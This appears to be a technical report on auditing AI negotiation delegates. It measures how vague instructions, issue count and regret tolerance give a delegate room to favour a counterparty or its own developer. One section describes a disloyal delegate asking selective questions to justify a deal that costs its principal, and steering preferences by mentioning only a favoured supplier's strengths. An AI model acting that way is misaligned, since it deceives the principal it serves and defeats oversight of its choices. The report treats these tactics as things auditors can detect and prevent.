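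*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) defines dominance without counting corners, using a cone, which here is the set of all changes in the scores that count as improvements. If nothing is known about the weights, the cone contains only changes that lower no score. Each statement by the firm can widen the cone, for example by adding a small loss on price in return for a large gain in flexibility. A deal is undominated if no change in the cone leads from it to another attainable deal.

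### How many deals are undominated

The chance that one of two random deals dominates the other is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ if their scores on m objectives are independent, or 1 in 2 for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten.

The average number of undominated deals in a longer list follows from a similar argument. Sort the deals by the first objective. With two objectives, the deal in place k is undominated only if it beats all k − 1 deals above it on the second objective, which has a probability of 1/k. The average is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for n deals. Repeating the argument for each further objective gives these averages for 1,024 deals, the number that ten yes-or-no issues make:

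| Objectives | Average number of undominated deals | Share of all deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 29 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 159 | 16% |
| 7 | 408 | 40% |
| 10 | 781 | 76% |

Bentley and co-authors published a well-known analysis of this average in 1978. O'Neill (1978) derived it for bargaining, where each player's ranking of the outcomes serves as an objective. The abstract of *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* gives the example of someone who wants a person who scores highly on two independent attributes. Only about 23 of the world's four billion people would be undominated.

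*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) explains that, for a fixed number of objectives d, the average number of undominated deals approaches (ln n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)! as the number of deals n grows. An auditor should not use this formula for short lists, because with 1,024 deals and seven objectives it gives 154 undominated deals instead of 408.

Allmendinger and colleagues counted undominated solutions in 30 random problems with ten yes-or-no choices each. Each choice contributed its own random amount to every objective, and they varied the number of objectives from 2 to 20. Under 5% of solutions were undominated with 2 objectives, about half with 7, and over 99% with 20.

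Two mathematical thresholds help explain these figures. Ilienko and Jin cite an earlier result that a given point among n random points is almost certainly dominated if the number of objectives grows more slowly than ln n (6.9 for 1,024 points), and almost certainly undominated if it grows faster. They prove that dominated points disappear only when the number of objectives rises clearly above 2 log₂ n (20 for 1,024 points). At exactly 20, the expected number of dominated points is about one. Both results concern independent points and very large n, but they fit the experiment well.

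Once nearly every deal is undominated, the slack is close to the beneficiary's full range over the attainable deals. The undominated deals then also differ greatly from each other. In Allmendinger and colleagues' experiment, with more than 13 objectives, two undominated solutions differed on as many choices, on average, as two random solutions.

### More issues with the same number of objectives

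If new issues add deals but no objectives, the number of undominated deals usually grows much more slowly, but in extreme cases every deal is undominated. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) describes a problem in which each item's benefit and cost are the same power of two, with a different power for each item. Any selection with a higher total benefit also has a higher total cost, so all 2ⁿ selections from n items are undominated. A contract would behave like this if each optional clause raised the firm's utility at one corner of its weights and lowered it by the same amount at the other.

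Such exact matches are unlikely in practice. In smoothed analysis, researchers let an adversary choose the problem, then add random noise to its numbers. In Röglin's version, the adversary picks the benefits freely but can only choose an interval of length 1/φ for each cost, which is then drawn at random from that interval. The expected number of undominated selections for n items is at most n²φ + 1. With 20 items and costs drawn from between 0 and 1 (φ = 1), the bound is 401 out of more than a million possible selections.

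With more objectives, the bounds become much looser. For one arbitrary objective and d random linear ones, *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (Moitra and O'Donnell, 2012) proves an upper bound that grows like n²ᵈ. For d = 3, the exponent of n is 6, down from about 97 in earlier work. But with 20 yes-or-no choices and four objectives, the bound is larger than the total number of solutions, so it shows how fast the number of Pareto optimal solutions can grow but doesn't usefully estimate that number.

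*Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (Goyal and Rademacher, 2011) proves a lower bound on the average number of undominated solutions when every combination of choices is allowed and each choice has an independent effect on each objective, equally likely to be positive or negative. With 20 choices, the average is at least 10 for two objectives, 48 for three and 145 for four.

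### Why negotiations break the independence assumption

Most of these results assume that how well a deal does on one objective is independent of how well it does on the others. In a negotiation, the counterparty usually concedes on one issue in return for another, so a deal with a good price is likely to have poor flexibility. Because of this negative correlation, fewer deals are dominated and more remain undominated.

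The shape of the attainable set can affect the number of undominated deals as much as the number of objectives does. Golin's *Maxima in Convex Regions* studies n points, here standing for possible deals, drawn uniformly at random from a convex region. With two objectives, if one point in the region is best on both, the average number of undominated points grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Otherwise it grows like the square root of n, so 100 times as many deals means about ten times as many undominated ones. With d objectives, it grows like n¹⁻¹ᐟᵈ if no point in the region is best on two objectives at once. Trade-offs between objectives are closer to this case than to independent scores.

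Correlation can also keep the number of undominated options small. Röglin mentions a study of the German railway timetable that compared connections by travel time, fare and number of changes. The researchers never found more than eight undominated connections between two stations. Röglin suggests that this may be because the objectives are correlated, and a fast connection probably often has few changes too. An auditor who knows only the number of issues therefore cannot reliably estimate how many deals are undominated.

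### A model with K equal issues

A constructed example, similar to the earlier 100-issue contract, shows how differently the count and the slack can behave. Suppose a contract has an even number K of yes-or-no issues. The principal wants to win all of them, and its weights on the issues could be any positive numbers. The counterparty gains 1 from each issue it keeps and refuses any deal that leaves it with fewer than half of them. The developer earns 1 for each issue the principal wins within a particular half of the issues.

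A deal in which the principal wins fewer than half the issues is dominated, because the counterparty would also accept a deal that gives the principal one more. If the principal wins exactly half, then under any other deal with the same number of wins, the principal loses at least one issue won under this one. The principal would prefer this deal if that issue had enough weight, so no other deal dominates it.

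| Issues (K) | Attainable deals | Undominated deals | Developer's slack | Counterparty's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 638 | 252 | 5 | 0 |

The number of undominated deals nearly doubles with each added issue. The developer's slack grows only linearly, because its gain runs from zero, when the principal wins none of the paying issues, to K/2, when it wins all of them. The counterparty always keeps K/2 issues, so it gains nothing from influencing the choice. (The undominated share of attainable deals actually falls, from 67% with two issues to 39% with ten, unlike in the experiment with random objectives.)

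If a loyal delegate chose at random among the undominated deals, the developer would expect to earn K/4. A disloyal delegate could raise that by at most K/4, which also grows linearly with K.

#### Unequal issues

Differences in issue size can increase the counterparty's slack, depending on what limits its concessions. Suppose half of the K issues are worth 1 to the counterparty and the other half 3. If its negotiators may concede any half of the issues, the counterparty gets the most when they keep the large ones and the least when they keep the small ones, so its slack is K. If they may instead accept any deal that leaves the counterparty with at least half the total value, the slack is much smaller.

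| Issues (K) | Slack if it concedes up to half the issues | Slack if it needs half the value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 |

In the last column, the slack never reaches 3, the value of one large issue. A deal is dominated if the counterparty could make another concession and still accept the deal, as with prices that move in steps. This argument requires that the counterparty can concede each issue separately and that its total gain is the sum of its gains on each issue.

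#### A divisible price

If the price can fall freely, the counterparty has no slack, whatever the number of issues, but the developer's slack can increase. Suppose the principal can now buy more issues for 1 each or give some up for a discount of 1 each, and the weight on price is also unknown. All 2ᴷ combinations of issues are then undominated, because each extra issue won raises the price.

A developer that earns 1 for every issue the principal wins has no slack in the original model, because the principal always wins K/2 issues. With the divisible price, the principal can win from 0 to K issues, so the developer's slack is K. This developer would want the delegate to buy as many issues as possible, and the delegate could defend doing so by saying that the principal might care little about money.

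#### A developer that shares the principal's interests

If the developer in the original model earns 1 for each win on m of the K issues, instead of on exactly half, its slack is the smaller of m and K − m. With ten issues, the slack is 3 when m is 3, 5 when m is 5, 3 again when m is 7, and 0 when m is 10. In the last case, the developer wants the principal to win but doesn't care which issues the principal wins.

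The slack also disappears if the principal has already settled the trade-offs that matter to the developer. Suppose half the issues pay, and the principal says that every paying issue matters more than every other issue. Any deal that misses a paying issue must win a non-paying one, so swapping the two improves the deal for the principal. Only the deal that wins all the paying issues is therefore undominated. If the principal says the opposite, only the deal that wins none of the paying issues is undominated. The developer earns K/2 in the first case and nothing in the second, but it has no slack in either. The slack depends on whether the developer's payments vary along a trade-off that the principal has left open.

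### When slack per issue rises or falls

If gains add up across issues, the slack is at most the sum of the beneficiary's stakes in the individual issues. How quickly the slack grows therefore depends largely on the beneficiary's stake in each new issue.

| Beneficiary and stakes | Slack with K issues | Slack per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer earns 1 on half the issues | K/2 | Level at 1/2 |
| Developer earns 1 on a single issue | 1 | Falls as 1/K |
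| Developer earns k for a win on issue k | K²/4 | Rises as K/4 |
| Counterparty needs a fixed share of the total value | Less than the largest issue | Falls if issue sizes are capped |

Slack per issue can also rise when all the issues have the same stakes. One reason is that dominance may exclude many deals when there are few objectives but almost none when there are many. Slack then grows faster than the beneficiary's full range until it equals that range, after which it can grow only as fast as the range does.

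Slack can also grow faster than the number of issues when gains depend on combinations of issues. If the developer receives a bonus of 1 for every pair of paying issues that the principal wins, its slack from these bonuses rises from 1 with four issues to 3 with six and 10 with ten.

### Simulating the effect of issue count

Someone who wants to know whether complexity itself creates slack has to change the number of issues without also changing how much money is at stake or how vague the instructions are. A suitable simulation could work as follows:

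1. For each issue count, say 4, 8, 12 and 16, draw the counterparty's cost of conceding each issue and the developer's payment for it. Use the same distributions and the same correlation between them throughout.
2. Rescale the costs to add up to €1,000 and the payments to add up to €500.
3. Let the counterparty accept any deal that leaves it with at least €500.
4. Limit how much more one issue can matter to the principal than another, for example to 1.5 times as much, and use the same limit for every issue count.
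5. Apply the dominance test (a regret tolerance would add a further effect) and find each beneficiary's highest and lowest gains by optimisation, since a random sample of deals would understate the slack.
6. Repeat this several hundred times for each issue count. Report the slack in euros, the slack as a share of the beneficiary's range, and the number of undominated deals separately.

The equal-issue model would be a poor choice for this simulation because its deals tie when all weights are equal. The developer's slack would be K/2 even if the principal had stated those weights exactly, so the model could not show whether vagueness had stayed constant.

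The second step prevents the most obvious mistake, which is to attribute an increase in slack to complexity when it comes from extra money. Suppose each paying issue in the K-issue model is worth €100 to the developer. The slack then rises from €100 with two issues to €500 with ten, but only because the total payment rises too. If the payments always add up to €500, the slack is €500 in both cases.

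Fixing the total also allows a check on the software. The counterparty's slack must be less than the size of its largest issue. If no issue is more than twice the average size, the slack must be less than €500 with four issues and less than €125 with sixteen. Dividing the same money among more issues therefore pushes the counterparty's slack towards zero, but the developer's slack need not fall.

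Vagueness is harder to hold constant as the number of issues changes. With two issues, a weight within 0.1 of equality lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so one issue can matter at most 1.5 times as much as the other. With ten issues, the same margin allows any weight from 0 to 0.2, so some issues may not matter at all. If one deal wins three of the ten issues and another wins five of the others, the second deal does not dominate the first, because its five issues could all have zero weight. If instead no issue can matter more than 1.5 times as much as any other, the first deal's three issues are worth at most as much as 4.5 of the second deal's, so the second deal dominates.

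The number of corners is a misleading measure of vagueness here. With ten issues, the ratio limit produces 1,022 corners and the margin of 0.1 produces 252, even though the ratio limit keeps every weight between about 0.07 and 0.14.

To see how much each mistake contributes, the researcher can run the simulation with both stakes and vagueness fixed, with only stakes fixed, with only vagueness fixed, and with neither fixed.

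Another way to keep the stakes fixed is to start with many issues and bundle them, so that the parties settle several at once. The slack then depends on which issues are bundled together. Suppose the principal wins half of 12 equal issues, six of which pay the developer, and the researcher groups them into six pairs. If each pair contains either two paying issues or none, the developer's slack remains 6. If each pair contains one paying and one non-paying issue, the developer earns 3 whichever three pairs the principal wins, so its slack is zero. The researcher should therefore average over many random bundlings for each number of issues.

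## How slack changes with the vagueness of the instructions

Under the dominance test, more precise instructions can lower the slack or leave it unchanged, and can raise it only if some deals tie. How far the slack falls depends on which trade-offs the principal settles.

### Measuring vagueness

The simplest measure of vagueness is the width of the interval in which each weight can lie. If a firm gives price 40 to 60 percent of the weight, the width is 0.2. With more than two issues, widths miss constraints that link the weights. If a firm ranks price above delivery and delivery above flexibility, the weight on price can lie between 0.33 and 1, on delivery between 0 and 0.5, and on flexibility between 0 and 0.33. Those intervals alone would also allow weights of 0.4, 0.28 and 0.32, which wrongly rank flexibility above delivery.

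Volume, the share of all possible weightings that fit the principal's statements, takes such links into account. A complete ranking of three issues leaves one sixth of the weightings, and a complete ranking of ten leaves about one in 3.6 million. But the volume drops to zero as soon as the principal states one trade-off exactly, even if other preferences remain open. A firm that says delivery matters exactly half as much as price may have said nothing about flexibility, which could have all the weight or none.

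An auditor can also count unanswered comparisons, meaning pairs of deals that the utility set does not rank. This works even when issues interact and no weights exist. However, near-copies of a deal inflate the count, as do pairs in which both deals fail the test anyway.

The six deals make 15 pairs. With two issues, width and volume are the same number.

| What the firm says | Price weights | Width | Unranked pairs | Counterparty's slack | Developer's slack |
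|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1 | 12 | €600 | €40 |
| "Price matters more" | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 5 | €100 | €40 |
| "Price is 40 to 60 percent" | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | €300 | €30 |

The last instruction is the most precise by every measure, but the counterparty has less slack when the firm says only that price matters more. That statement rules out C, which is worth twice as much to the counterparty as B. The interval limits the developer's slack more, because it rules out A, which pays no commission. A measure of vagueness therefore can't reliably predict the slack if it ignores the beneficiary's gains.

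### Why precision cannot raise slack under dominance

As explained earlier, narrowing the utility set can make a dominated deal pass only if every deal that dominated it now ties with it at all the remaining weightings. If the attainable deals stay fixed and no such ties arise, every deal that passes after the narrowing also passed before it. The beneficiary's highest gain among passing deals therefore cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall, so the slack cannot rise.

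The rule can fail when options tie. If the firm says that price matters at least as much as flexibility, A and B pass, and the counterparty's slack is €100. If the firm then adds that the two matter equally, B and C tie at 0.65 and both pass, so the slack rises to €300. The increase leaves the firm no worse off, because B and C are now worth the same to it.

Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo (2017), in *Modeling project preferences in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis*, prove the corresponding result for a manager choosing a portfolio of projects. Ties do no harm in their model as long as the smaller set of weightings has an interior instead of shrinking to a point or a line. This is because the difference in value between two portfolios is linear in the weights, so if it is zero throughout such a set, it is zero everywhere. In their example with two criteria, three portfolios are undominated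 at first, and only one remains after the manager says that the first criterion matters at least as much as the second.

By contrast, more precise instructions can let more deals pass a regret test with a fixed tolerance, because the added precision can lower a deal's maximum regret but never raise it. The table shows the effect for a tolerance of 0.2.

| Price weights | Counterparty's slack under dominance | Deals within the regret tolerance | Counterparty's slack under the regret test |
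|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 to 0.78 | €600 | E | €0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | €300 | B, C, E | €400 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | €300 | A, B, C, D, E | €600 |

In the first row, every deal except E could turn out more than 0.2 worse than the best one. In the last row, the possible losses are small enough for A to pass, although B is better than A at every allowed weight. Requiring deals to pass both tests does not restore the rule, since the slack would still rise from zero in the first row to €300 in the second. An auditor who wants to know how much slack comes from vagueness alone should use the dominance test.

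### Four issues with uncertain weights

In this constructed example, the parties have four issues to settle, and the counterparty will let the principal win any two. The principal's weights on the issues are roughly 5, 4, 3 and 2, each uncertain by plus or minus d. The developer earns 1 for each of the last two issues that the principal wins. (The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their total would not change which deals dominate.)

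Winning issues 1 and 2 dominates winning issues 1 and 3 if issue 2 weighs at least as much as issue 3 under every allowed weighting. In the least favourable case, issue 2 has weight 4 − d and issue 3 has weight 3 + d, so the dominance holds as long as d is at most 0.5. The other comparisons change in the same way, when d exceeds 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

| d | Undominated deals (issues won) | Number | Developer's slack |
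|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1+2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1+2, 1+3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1+2, 1+3, 1+4, 2+3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.7 | All six | 6 | 2 |

The developer's slack rises in steps, to 1 when d passes 0.5 and to 2 when d passes 1.5. Between those points, more precise instructions don't reduce it, so a principal who lowers d from 1.4 to 0.6 leaves the slack at 1. An auditor who compares only two nearby levels of vagueness may therefore wrongly conclude that vagueness has no effect.

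If the principal instead ranks the issues in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the slack is zero at any d. Winning issues 1 and 2 dominates every other deal, because each of the others gives up at least one of them for something ranked lower. Any other strict ranking would also remove the slack, because the deal that wins the two top-ranked issues would be the only undominated one.

Adding the ranking at d = 1.7 removes about 66% of the allowed combinations of weights by volume and leaves no slack. Reducing d from 1.7 to 0.7 without the ranking removes 97% of them and still leaves a slack of 1.

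Rankings work well here because the deals swap one issue for another. They work less well when the choice is between one important issue and several lesser ones. For example, the counterparty might offer either issue 1 alone or issues 2 and 3 together. When d is 0.4, issue 1 is worth at most 5.4 and the other two together are worth at least 6.2, so the intervals show that the second offer is better. A ranking isn't enough to establish this because it doesn't show whether the two lesser issues together are worth more than the most important one.

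### Choosing the next question

Suppose the principal will answer one more question. Under dominance, an answer can reduce the slack only if it removes the passing deal worth most to the beneficiary or the one worth least, so the natural question is which of those two the principal prefers. If the principal picks one, it scores at least as high as the other under every remaining utility function, so the other is dominated and drops out. The slack then falls, unless another passing deal gives the beneficiary the same gain as the one removed. If the principal finds the two equally good, both may stay, but the principal does equally well with either. If the principal cannot say, the slack stays the same.

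When the firm has said nothing about its weights, D is worth most to the counterparty and A least. Suppose the firm is asked to compare these two. If it prefers A, only A and B remain, and the slack falls from €600 to €100. If it prefers D, only C and D remain, and the slack falls to €200. The earlier procedure for reducing maximum regret starts by asking about E and A instead. If the firm prefers E, then B, C and D remain, and the slack is still €500. That procedure aims to limit the firm's possible loss rather than the slack.

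The rule can fail when deals are tied. The developer earns nothing from either A or D, so removing one of them leaves the developer's slack at €40. No single comparison among the six deals is sure to reduce that slack. A more thorough auditor would calculate the slack after each possible answer to each candidate question, then choose the question that leaves the least slack in the worst case. In the four-issue example with d at 1.7, comparing issues 1 and 2 with issues 3 and 4 halves the slack whichever pair the principal prefers, and a full ranking removes it.

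Research on project portfolios offers ways to shorten the search. *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) develops a method for choosing portfolios under incomplete information. Demel (2010), describing this method, notes that projects included in two portfolios add the same value to both. Likewise, a question comparing two deals needs to mention only the issues on which they differ. *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008) sorts projects into core (in every undominated portfolio), exterior (in none) and borderline (in some). Only further information about borderline projects can shrink the undominated set. In the four-issue example with d at 0.7, the principal wins issue 1 in both undominated deals and issue 4 in neither. More precise weights for those two issues would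 therefore not help choose between the deals, but a single comparison of issues 2 and 3 would determine which is better.

Other rules for choosing questions do not depend on who gains. Pape cites earlier advice to start with the widest weight ranges, but this does not help when all the ranges are equally wide, as in the four-issue example. For uncertain scores, Pape suggests starting with the option whose score would help rule out the most other options. Tervonen and colleagues look for projects that are in few of the potentially optimal portfolios but are in the best portfolio over a large share of the weights. Selecting such a project rules out many portfolios but few weightings, so the result is less sensitive to a mistake in an earlier answer. They also advise asking for one statement at a time, because each answer changes which question is most useful next. An auditor could adapt their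 approach by using the range of the beneficiary's gain instead of the number of portfolios.

Questions also take up the principal's time. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, work out when an agent should interrupt its user. In their model, the agent has a probability distribution for the user's utility from each possible agreement, and asking reveals the exact figure at a cost c. For each agreement, the agent finds the index z that solves

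E[max(0, x − z)] = c

where x is the uncertain value of proposing that agreement, allowing for the chance that the other side refuses. The agent asks about the agreement with the highest index and stops once its best known option is worth more than any remaining index.

In the paper's example, a software buyer has two offers. The first has a utility anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. Both average 0.5, but at a question cost of 0.2, the first has an index of 0.37 and the second 0.30. The agent should ask about the first offer because its utility could be as high as 1.

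Baarslag and Gerding tested the policy in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible agreements each. It earned more than four simpler policies, such as asking about everything or asking at random, at every penalty per question from 0.1 to 0.7. Above a penalty of about 0.65, it was best to ask nothing and break off the negotiation. They add that when utility is a weighted sum, asking about the issue weights could be more effective than asking about whole agreements, as with the ranking in the four-issue example. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) developed another rule for when to stop asking.

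These policies serve the user's expected utility and don't account for the other parties' gains. A loyal delegate might reasonably skip a question because the two deals are almost equally good for its principal, even though €500 of the counterparty's money depends on the answer. An auditor should therefore not assume that the delegate ought to have asked every question that would have reduced the slack.

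### How much preference information reaches an agent

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares written instructions with example choices. In the experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

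| What the agent received | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Written instructions improved on no information by only six percentage points. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if the pairs were hard to rank or tested for common departures from expected utility theory. Two easy choices were not enough, probably because most people answer them the same way. This fits the four-issue example, where how useful an answer is depends on what it settles.

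The instructions Claude wrote did better than people's own, which suggests that people struggle to put their preferences into words, but Claude's were also much longer, at 1,546 characters on average against 239. These percentages do not measure the width of the remaining utility set, and choosing between lotteries is simpler than settling a contract. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75%, so some of the remaining errors may come from people choosing inconsistently.

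A principal's past choices and written instructions can also conflict, and they led Claude to different predictions in 25% of cases. When given both, agents running on Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and agents running on GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of their own conflicts. Two delegates with the same information may therefore act on different utility sets, and an auditor has to decide whether past choices count as statements of preference.

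A principal may also not have formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) introduces CoShop, a benchmark in which simulated shoppers form their preferences while talking with an AI agent. On average, the shoppers start with preferences on about two to four of the 37 to 88 features that apply to the clothes, films or books they want. They can state some further preferences when asked, but others only after the agent shows examples or explains a technical point.

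Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all of a shopper's preferences at the start. When it had to learn them in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. In these conversations, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories.

Saracay and colleagues checked their assumptions with 25 people shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. "I can't say" is often a temporary answer, so a delegate may be able to reduce the slack by explaining what is at stake in a comparison and asking again. The simulated shoppers are probably easier to help than real ones, since they form a preference after a single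 message and never change it.

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel tasks that include preferences users form only when an agent shows them something relevant. For example, a runner may want carbon-fibre plates only after hearing that some shoes have them. An agent cannot discover such a preference by asking direct questions. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Prompting the models to reason about their uncertainty did not improve the results.

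### When the delegate chooses the questions

A delegate that favours the counterparty or its developer can preserve the slack by asking nothing, or it can ask selectively. Suppose the delegate favours the counterparty, and the firm's true price weight is 0.45, which the firm has not stated. The delegate asks whether the firm prefers A or D. The firm truthfully answers D, which leaves C and D as the only undominated deals. The delegate then signs D and can cite the firm's answer to defend the choice.

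The counterparty gains €800, the most it could have gained from any undominated deal before the question. Yet its slack has fallen from €600 to €200, so an auditor who saw only the final slack would think the delegate had little room to favour anyone. The firm gets a utility of 0.55 from D but would have got 0.665 from C. A question about C and D would have shown that the firm prefers C and ruled out D.

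The delegate was right to ask about A and D, as the rule above recommends, but it should have gone on to ask more questions. An auditor should therefore compute the slack twice, once from the original brief and once after the principal's answers, and check which question would have separated the remaining deals.

A delegate can also influence its principal's preferences by what it tells the principal. The proof that precision cannot raise slack assumes that the principal's answers only remove utility functions from the set. But if the delegate mentions a feature the principal had never considered, the principal may start to value it, and a previously dominated deal may then pass. A delegate whose developer earns a commission from one supplier could mention only the features in which that supplier is strong. The record should therefore include both the principal's statements and what the delegate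 had told the principal before each one.

Principals may not notice when a delegate uses an uninformative method to learn their preferences. Ellis and Huang let people decide whether an agent should act on their choices or on their written instructions. Among people for whom one option was more accurate than the other, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance. It is safer to fix the rule for choosing questions before the negotiation starts, or to have someone with no stake in the deal ask the questions.

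## How slack changes with the regret tolerated

Raising the regret tolerance can only add deals to the passing set, so the slack never falls. How fast it rises depends mainly on how quickly the principal's loss grows with distance from the principal's best deal. The growth laws below follow from calculus and the definition of regret, not from experiments.

### When a small loss buys a large gain

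In a constructed example, a firm buys software licences at a fixed price per seat, and its ideal order is 1,000 seats. At that number, one more seat is worth almost exactly what it costs, so a slightly larger order barely hurts the firm. Extra seats cost the vendor nothing to supply, so it keeps their whole price. Let x be the fraction by which the order exceeds 1,000 seats, and suppose the firm loses x² and the vendor gains x, both as shares of the contract's value. A regret tolerance of ε allows the order if x² ≤ ε, so the vendor can gain up to √ε.

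| Regret tolerance | Vendor's largest gain | Vendor's gain per euro the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% | €20 |
| 1% | 10% | €10 |
| 4% | 20% | €5 |
| 9% | 30% | €3.33 |

The delegate could also order too few seats, which would cost the vendor just as much, so the full slack is 2√ε. If the firm loses cx² and the vendor gains gx, the largest gain is g√(ε/c).

Under this law, the firm has to cut the tolerance to a quarter to halve the vendor's possible gain. A flatter optimum would let the vendor gain more at the same tolerance. If the firm lost x⁴ instead of x², a tolerance of 1% would let the vendor gain 32%.

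Economists know the idea behind the square-root law from work that George Akerlof and Janet Yellen published in 1985. They argued that people and firms who fall slightly short of maximising lose only a second-order amount, roughly the square of their deviation, but can still cause first-order changes in the economy. For example, a firm may lose little profit by leaving its prices unchanged after the money supply changes, but many firms doing so can noticeably change employment. In a negotiation, the first-order effect of the delegate's deviation is on the beneficiary.

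The square-root law takes this simple form only if the firm's ideal order is known. If the ideal could be anywhere within 10% of 1,000 seats, an order of 1,000 could be 10% off, so its maximum regret is 1%. Every other order has a higher maximum regret. A tolerance of 1% therefore leaves no slack, and a tolerance of 4% lets the vendor gain 10%, instead of the 20% it could gain if the ideal were known. If the ideal can be off by a fraction a in either direction, the vendor's largest gain is √ε − a.

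But when the ideal is unknown, every order from 900 to 1,100 seats is undominated, since each could be the ideal. An auditor who uses only the dominance test would therefore let the vendor gain 10% whatever the tolerance. Requiring both tests limits the gain to the smaller of a and √ε − a, so raising the tolerance above 4% does not increase it.

### When each euro of loss buys a euro of gain

If price is the only issue, each euro of regret that the firm tolerates lets the counterparty gain one euro. The firm's best attainable price is the lowest one the counterparty would accept. The firm would still benefit from a further cut, so even a small overpayment costs it the full amount overpaid. The same happens with any issue whose best attainable value is at a limit that the firm would benefit from going beyond. A tolerance of 1% then allows a gain of 1%, and halving the tolerance halves the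 gain.

The earlier version of the six-deal example, in which prices can fall freely, shows the same pattern. With a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the cheapest version of package C has a maximum regret of 0.042, the lowest of any deal. As the tolerated regret rises above 0.042, the counterparty's slack grows by about €167 for every 0.01.

| Regret tolerance | Counterparty's slack |
|---|---|
| 0.042 | €0 |
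| 0.05 | €133 |
| 0.06 | €300 |
| 0.07 | €467 |

A freely negotiable price also replaces the square-root law with a linear one for the software vendor. A loyal delegate would then order 1,500 seats instead of 1,000, because extra seats cost the vendor nothing and are worth something to the firm until it has 1,500. The delegate would also push the total price down until the vendor reached its reservation value. No other deal could raise the two parties' combined gain, so the firm would lose whatever the vendor gained. A tolerance of 1% of the original contract's value would let the vendor gain 1%, not 10%.

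A developer that earns a commission on each seat would still benefit from the square-root law if the delegate could not bargain the commission away. Ordering 1,400 or 1,600 seats instead of 1,500 costs the firm 1% of the original contract's value, even with the vendor at its reservation value. The developer's commission can therefore vary by the amount paid on 200 seats within the same tolerance. An auditor who tightens the tolerance in such a contract protects the firm more against overpaying the vendor than against being steered by the developer.

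### Jumps in the six-deal example

With indivisible packages, the slack changes only when the tolerance reaches another deal's maximum regret. The table allows any price weight and also shows what happens if the firm can split its order between packages.

| Regret tolerance | Whole packages that pass | Counterparty's slack | Developer's slack | Counterparty's slack if orders can be split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
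| 0.35 | None | – | – | €0 |
| 0.4 | E | €0 | €0 | €300 |
| 0.5 | B, C, E | €400 | €30 | €550 |
| 0.6 | B, C, E, F | €700 | €40 | €720 |
| 1.0 | All six | €800 | €50 | €800 |

For whole packages, raising the tolerance from 0.41 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it further to 0.5 adds €400 to the counterparty's slack. A tolerance of exactly 0.5 is a poor choice because a tiny error in B's or C's scores could decide whether that package passes. A tolerance of 0.55 admits the same three packages and leaves room for small errors.

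If orders can be split, the slack rises smoothly and ever more slowly. Between tolerances of 0.35 and 0.4, each extra 0.01 adds €60, while between 0.6 and 1.0 it adds €2 on average. The slack always grows this way when deals are divisible and both the utilities and the beneficiary's gain are linear. For example, if one deal passes at a tolerance of 0.4 and another at 0.6, an equal mixture of them passes at 0.5 and gives the beneficiary the average of the two gains. The highest gain at 0.5 is therefore at least the average of the highest gains at 0.4 and 0.6, and the lowest gain is at most the average of the lowest gains.

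### One tolerance for many issues

Suppose a contract has K issues like the number of seats, which can take any value, unlike the yes-or-no issues in the earlier K-issue model. When the delegate moves an issue by x, the firm loses x² and the beneficiary gains x. If a single tolerance ε covers the total loss, the beneficiary does best when the delegate moves every issue by the same amount, √(ε/K). The total gain is then K√(ε/K) = √(Kε).

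With 16 issues and a tolerance of 1%, each issue is 2.5% away from the firm's ideal, and the beneficiary gains 40% of one issue's value. The firm loses only about 0.06% on each issue, so an auditor who examines the issues one at a time could easily miss the pattern. If the losses were linear, the same tolerance would give the beneficiary a gain of 1% however many issues there were, unless the beneficiary gained more per unit of the firm's loss on some issues than on others.

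The result changes if the auditor rescales the firm's utility so that its total stays fixed as issues are added. The loss on each issue then counts for 1/K as much, so the tolerance allows a deviation of √ε on every issue, and the total gain is K√ε. The auditor may also keep the beneficiary's total stake fixed, which divides the beneficiary's gain by K. The table shows the largest gain in each case at a tolerance of 1%.

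| What the auditor keeps fixed as issues are added | Formula | 1 issue | 4 issues | 16 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither total | √(Kε) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The firm's total utility | K√ε | 10% | 40% | 160% |
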